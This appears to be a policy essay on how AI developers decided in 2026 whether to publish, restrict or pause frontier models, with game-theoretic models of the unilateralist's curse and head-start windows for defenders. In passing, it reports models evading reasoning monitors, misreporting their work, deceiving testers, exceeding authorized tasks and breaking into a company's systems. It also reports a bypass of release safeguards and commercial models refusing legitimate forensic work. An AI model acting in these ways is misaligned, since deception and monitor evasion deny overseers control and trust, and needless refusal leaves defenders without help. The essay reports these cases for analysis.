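When a developer restricts a model's weights, skilled attackers such as state agencies can try to steal the model, distill it or wait for another company to release a similar one. Ordinary defenders also look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, so they gain the model's capabilities only if somebody publishes a model that has them.

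Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, λ a year. The chance that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), so publishing today raises its chance of having the capability at that date by the remainder, e^(−λt). His illustrative rates are 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is withheld, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute after a year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing adds 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding a model delays defenders more than attackers.

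That is the strongest form of the replacement argument, and Commey shows that it fails easily. With substitution rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publishing adds almost four times as much for attackers. Opportunistic attackers are very unlikely to find a substitute, so they gain nearly the full benefit of publication. An attacker may also get more use out of the same model than a defender.

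He also tests the compromise of giving defenders a head start. If selected defenders need about five months on average to put protection in place, and skilled attackers need about a year to find a substitute, the defenders finish first 72% of the time, given a long enough window. If the attackers needed only four months, the shortest lag AISI measured, that chance would be 45%, however long the window. Commey warns that this is only an illustration, because the lag between release dates is not the same as the time an attacker needs. Whether a head start works evidently depends on how quickly people install the fixes.

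With his starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, and immediate release with safeguards comes close behind. Controlled access does clearly worse, and release with minimal safeguards does worst. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then release | 31.3% |
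| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal safeguards | 6.8% |

Commey himself says these percentages are not the probabilities that a policy is right, because he chose the ranges and had no data to estimate them from. When he widened the ranges, controlled access won 32.3% of the time, about as often as release with safeguards. It won only 2.5% of the time when opportunistic misuse was rare and 38.2% when it was common. The benefits he assigned to openness affected the result at least as much as the speed of substitution did. He assumed that every group's search is independent and that a substitute either works or doesn't. He also represented the impossibility of recalling the weights as a one-time penalty, and for a model that could help cause a pandemic, the result depends almost entirely on the size of that penalty.

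Commey's model also treats a rival's release as something that happens at a certain rate. This omits what matters most for the curse, which is that rivals also choose whether to publish and may be making the same argument. Suppose that a published model does a net harm of 1 unit a month, and that three developers each expect one of the others to publish in four months. Going first adds only 4 units of harm, so a developer that gains 5 from being first will publish even if it counts the public's loss in full. If all three had held back for five years, they would have prevented 60 units of harm. Each developer's forecast was correct only because the others were making the same forecast.

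In this situation, the replacement argument gives a single developer good reason to expect little from its own restraint, but it is a bad reason to oppose a rule that would bind all developers.

### Restriction and concentrated power

Opponents of restriction often grant that some models are dangerous but consider it more dangerous for a handful of companies to decide who may use them. If everybody defers to the laboratories that keep their weights closed, those laboratories gain control over a technology that other firms, governments and individuals increasingly need. The open letter's signatories warn of a few providers becoming "single points of failure". The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a milder argument in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. The firm finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but thinks that restricting access may favour large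 AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, met this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in to its own systems. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused, apparently because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying real attack commands from an attacker writing them. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. Commey, who describes the case, notes that one incident cannot show how often this happens, and that critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing it.

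Profit strengthens the objection, because a company that sells access to a closed model earns money from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer. Commey therefore expects such a company to prefer more restriction than the public would want. He adds that a company may also restrict too little, publishing weights because a free model undercuts a competitor or draws customers to its other products, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

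Publishing weights spreads power less widely than the letter suggests. It lets others run and modify a model, and AISI agrees that this gives them a base that no provider can change or withdraw. But very few organisations can train a model like Kimi K3, and not many can run it. Users of open models still depend on a few companies to keep publishing new ones. Amodei's main fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments.

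Wrongly withholding a model's weights is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because a company cannot take weights back once they are public. This favours waiting, although people who have depended on one supplier for ten years may find it hard to leave. Concentration of power therefore seems a strong objection to letting companies withhold models indefinitely on their own judgment, but a fairly weak objection to a delay of some months or to outside testing.

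Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend deferring to whichever actor is most cautious. If a majority vote or a public institution decided, Anthropic's opinion would count no more than Moonshot's. Among current proposals, mandatory testing of both open and closed models comes closest to such an arrangement, because it takes the decision away from the company that profits from the release. Özcan and colleagues similarly propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

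David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has attacked this kind of regulation as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he expects long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which he says will not adopt the same constraints. The length of the queues would depend on how the system is designed, and Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely. China is the more serious problem. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global, and hopes that China's interest in preventing biological attacks will be enough to bring it in.

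Tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, as the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators in February 2026. Zhang, who quotes him, also notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that one of its own models would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. If a tester demanded proof of safety, no strong model would pass, and only those who could ignore the tester could publish. A workable rule needs to specify in advance which results would stop a release.

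### Errors, interests and the number of deciders

Some of the disagreement over open weights is about facts. Nobody has measured how quickly attackers find substitutes, how many people misuse a model only because it is free to download, or whether extra defenders produce enough extra protection. Commey lists these among six unmeasured quantities that his model requires. An honest developer can easily be too optimistic about such questions, and pooling evidence would help. The joint test of Kimi K3 by two governments is a start, although Moonshot did not have to wait for the result.

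The companies in this debate have commercial interests in it. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and cloud companies rent them out. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models, though Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected accusations of shielding that business. Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also sell closed models. The letter only asks the government not to restrict open weights and doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything. Both companies still keep their best models closed.

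One test from the start of the argument was to imagine that everybody learned the true effect of publishing model weights. If open models plainly helped attackers more than defenders, some signatories would presumably drop their support, while others would still want to sell chips. If open models helped defenders more, Anthropic would still lose customers to free competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much of either position would remain.

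The number of signatures is weak evidence of who is right. As with the warning about mirror bacteria, those who disagreed did not sign, and very few of the signatories could release a near-frontier model themselves. They are better understood as people affected by the decision, which entitles them to a say. Many others who did not sign have the same claim, such as the hospitals and water companies that a cyberattack would harm.

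The companies able to publish are far fewer, six if we count the three Chinese developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Suppose that publishing some future model would be mildly harmful (V* = −1) and that each company judges as the naive actors in the earlier model do.

| How the six companies decide | Independent deciders | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 6 | 65% |
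| The Chinese developers follow one national policy | 4 | 50% |
| The American companies always keep such models closed | 3 | 40% |
| Both of the above | 1 | 16% |

The true number is uncertain for reasons not in the table. Chinese developers share a government that encourages open-source AI, so a single policy could just as well lead them all to publish. Other developers may catch up, and thieves could steal a closed model's weights and publish them. The companies also have commercial reasons to publish or withhold weights, which the theoretical model does not include.

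A developer can learn little about the risks of publishing its model's weights from the fact that nobody has yet published a model as strong. In the case of the airborne HIV variant, the other scientists' silence was evidence that they thought publication harmful. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have an obvious commercial reason to keep their best weights private. They also care about safety, and some have limited even paid access to their strongest models in 2026, but a Chinese rival can't tell how much of their restraint comes from safety concerns and how much from commercial interest. It would learn more from a published test result or a stated reason.

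As the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls, more people can decide whether to release one. Matching GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $20 five years later. No agreement among six companies would have lasted through that change. An agreement can cover only the newest abilities, and only until others reach them.

American rules bind only some of the developers who could publish model weights. Chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but, as Commey notes, they cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. If the accusations about distillation are true, developers that sell access to closed models have also helped competitors build open ones, and so have contributed, without meaning to, to the kind of release they had refused to make.

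## AI developers limiting releases and pausing, 2026

A company can withdraw a closed model after release, which a developer that has published its model's weights cannot do. But nobody can undo what users do before the company reacts, and in 2026 the strongest closed models became good enough at breaking into computers for that to matter. Anthropic and OpenAI both limited releases that year and later paused some training. Each company decided alone, under rules it had written itself.

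### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use to find and fix flaws in their systems.

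Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It discussed the model with American officials, but there is no sign that it asked their permission. Most of the evidence of the model's abilities came from Anthropic's own tests. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Oracle's Gambit*, a paper on the timing of such releases, that AISI separately found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish.

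By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with the partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with added safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model.

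The release lasted three days. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around the safeguards. The White House then applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic found the order too complicated to apply customer by customer, so it withdrew both models everywhere for 18 days.

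So a closed release is reversible, at least when a government insists. The episode also resembles a spoiler case, because one government, acting on its own judgment, had the models removed from every country. The government may have had motives other than honest worry, since the order followed a public clash between Anthropic and the administration over military use of Claude. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, warns that officials could use such controls to discipline companies that displease them.

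### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a group of the company's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards each one requires. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. At that level, the company must have safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

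On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence that settled the question. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had already seen some of the test material, so it also tested Astra on 20 newer flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

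OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It restricted certain uses instead of withholding the whole model. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had promised to work with governments and safety institutes, and outsiders helped to attack the safeguards before launch, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

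Honest optimism could have influenced that decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had become harder to monitor. OpenAI watches a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI gave this limited weight because the model had mostly done so when told to, and because in other tests it was less likely to break safety restrictions. That interpretation is reasonable, but OpenAI had also built the safeguards and wanted to sell the model.

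On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". No outside body is known to have taken part in the decision.

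OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though its upcoming annual developer conference gave it a commercial reason to release the model. Waiting was easier because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. A company behind its rivals would have had more to lose by holding back.

By autumn the two companies had adopted similar practices, releasing models generally with safeguards and giving fuller cyber access to people they had vetted. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of this access to security professionals who qualified. But the companies had not agreed on a threshold. "Critical" is OpenAI's term, and a rival that judges the same abilities acceptable breaks no shared rule by releasing a model with them to everyone.

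### How long a head start should last

Landolt and colleagues point out that the companies' frameworks mostly govern whether to release a model, and give little guidance on who should get it first or for how long. They treat the question as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window during which only defenders have the new model. A window of zero means a public release, and under an embargo neither side gets the model. A defender and an attacker then race over one or more flaws in a piece of software.

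The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each round lasts a week, and each attempted step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model the player uses. For example, an attacker has a 14% chance of writing a working exploit in a given week with Claude Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview.

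These probabilities determine how long each side would take on average with a single flaw, excluding attacks that start from the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview (the rest use Opus 4.6) | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving everyone the better model speeds up both the attacker and the defender, but it widens the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks because the defender has more steps to complete. When only the defender has the model, the patch comes out first.

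Landolt and colleagues solved the full game backwards from its last week, and the results support the same conclusion. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's losses. When there are two flaws, the laboratory does best with a window of 24 weeks, which cuts the frequency of attacks to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues also redrew the probabilities 150 times for each of four steps from one model to the next, and some window did better than both public release and embargo in 80 to 95% of the draws.

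The length of the window is much less certain than its existence. The best window falls from 24 weeks to 12 with one flaw instead of two. GPT-5.1, playing a panel of five security experts, estimated the probabilities from published test scores. Landolt and colleagues chose the value for the cost of delay themselves because no public data exist.

Landolt and colleagues' most important omission, for the unilateralist's curse, is that they model only one laboratory. In their game, the attacker stays a generation behind for the whole window because nobody steals the model and no competitor releases a similar one. By AISI's estimates of how far open models trail in cyber ability, a comparable open model would become public at about the end of a 24-week window. A rival's approaching release would also raise the laboratory's cost of waiting, which shortens the best window in the game. Landolt and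 colleagues concede that a laboratory weighing its private costs may choose a shorter window than society needs.

### What critics say about restricted access

Critics of Project Glasswing object to a private company choosing who can use the best tools to defend themselves. The Stimson Center argues that gated releases and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and American agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and many organisations already can't keep up with the patches they need. The administration had also proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

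Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 supported the worry about power. When a question touched on hacking or biology, Anthropic switched the user to a weaker model and told them so. When it suspected users of training another model on the answers, it made the switch without telling them. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A company that can quietly give some customers worse answers has a kind of power that ordinary suppliers lack, even if it means well.

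The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but objects to making such restrictions permanent. Anthropic's stated aims are similar. It said from the start that it wanted people to be able to use models as strong as Mythos safely and at scale, and that an independent body might be the best place for the security work in the medium term, but six months later Anthropic still decided who qualified for access.

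The R Street Institute, an American research group that favours free markets, makes a different objection in *Model Panic*. It argues that restricting Mythos controlled one product while the ability spread anyway. Within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models together. The Japanese developer Sakana AI also reported that its system matched Mythos and Fable.

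These results are less damaging than they seem. The two firms searched code in which Anthropic had already announced serious flaws, which is probably easier than searching code that everybody believes is sound. Sakana's claim is about its own product. Anthropic had also predicted that others would catch up, which is why it hurried to help defenders. R Street's argument is a reason not to restrict a model indefinitely, but it doesn't rule out a head start of some months.

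### Pausing when rivals do not

Restricting a release does not address dangers that arise before it. OpenAI's own agents carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face during a security test. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it only a week later and afterwards deactivated one of the models involved, which it had never released. A shared rule about releases would not have covered that model.

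In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. The company wrote that this had caused great cost and delay, and that the new monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood that month to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had not formally agreed to do either.

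In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for its own models, that dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument supports the change. Lawfare quotes Anthropic describing its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This applies the replacement argument to a whole company.

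If every developer adopted the condition, though, it would almost never apply. Only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others, so only the leader would ever have to pause. Nobody would have to pause when the leaders were close together, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A pause would also reduce the lead that had triggered it, so a company four months ahead could resume after part of that time, whatever the state of its safeguards.

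On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he denied any safety incident and said the company wanted better safeguards first. Smaller experiments continued. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, but the company can end the delay without outside approval.

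### Letters, proposals and an accord

Some of the calls for a common rule came from employees of AI companies. In July they signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, though they could not commit their employers to anything. Commentary in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* described the stated purposes of a slowdown as fine but "a little vague", and recommended spending the extra time on specific projects, such as giving independent auditors money and plenty of practice.

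On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The news agency ANI reported that Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Each company could do this alone, but the other two steps depended on rivals and governments.

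On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

By early December there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. On 30 November Amodei published a second part, asking Congress to require risk assessments and audits and to let the government block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as companies proved their safeguards.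 The same day Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

| Measure, 2026 | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February | Only while Anthropic keeps it | Anthropic | Anthropic judges whether it must pause |
| Federal screening before release, June | No, companies volunteer | Selected frontier models | Federal officials, on unpublished terms |
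| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No | The employees who signed | Nobody |
| Evaluators inside companies, September | A public promise | Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators |
| White House accord, September | No | Six companies | Each company's board and an outside auditor |
| Amodei's plan, November | Only if Congress passes it | Developers at or near the frontier | Government agencies or licensed auditors |
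| OpenAI's plan, November | No | Developers of superintelligence | Not specified |

The federal screening comes from an executive order of 2 June, which lets officials examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the process voluntary and noted that the government had not published the details.

OpenAI's plan needs a common measure of model capability, because a shared limit would mean little if each company measured its own models. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to UA.News, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

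David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Amodei answered that the rules would apply only to developers of the strongest models, but he left regulators to decide which developers those are. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is capture, since industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, and the argument over AI is loud and public. Each side has money at stake, since a slowdown would save the laboratories some of the rapidly rising cost of each new model, while Jensen Huang, who opposes one, sells the chips for training them.

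### Optimism and competition

A developer may go ahead because it thinks its safeguards are good enough, or because it expects a rival to go ahead if it doesn't. Deference can correct the first belief if it is wrong. An outside evaluator who has seen several companies' models can tell a company that its safeguards are worse than it thinks, and a well-meaning developer would listen. Axios reported in November that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic already believed their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and Amodei confirmed some of the report. A company that consulted its own staff might therefore learn of risks its leaders had underrated.

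Deference does little about the second reason. In the model from the earlier sections, suppose five developers could each release a system with V* = −1. If each acts on its honest estimate of the system's value to the public, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%. Now suppose each also expects to gain 1 unit for itself by getting ahead of the others, and adds that to its estimate. Each then releases the system half the time, and the chance that at least one does rises to 97%. If the private gain were slightly more than 1, all five would release the system even if they shared their information and knew exactly how harmful it was.

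A binding vote on whether all five release the system or none does, by contrast, would remove the gain from being first, because it holds back rivals too. Voters who otherwise care about the public would then approve the release only 3% of the time, as in the earlier table. They would still be biased if they expected to profit from a joint release.

The developers' reasons mix safety and competition. OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra was about safety, and outsiders could examine it. Its case for common rules is about competition, because it says careful companies will otherwise lose to reckless ones. Anthropic's "calculated bet" appears to rest on competition and also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. Every laboratory may believe this about itself, and they can't all be right. Evaluators working inside several laboratories could test this belief, which is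 the part of the bet that deference could correct.

For the rest, the companies need a rule that binds them all, but they may not be legally allowed to write one. Competitors who agree to slow down could be breaking the law against cartels, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend might therefore be illegal among these companies unless a government authorised it.
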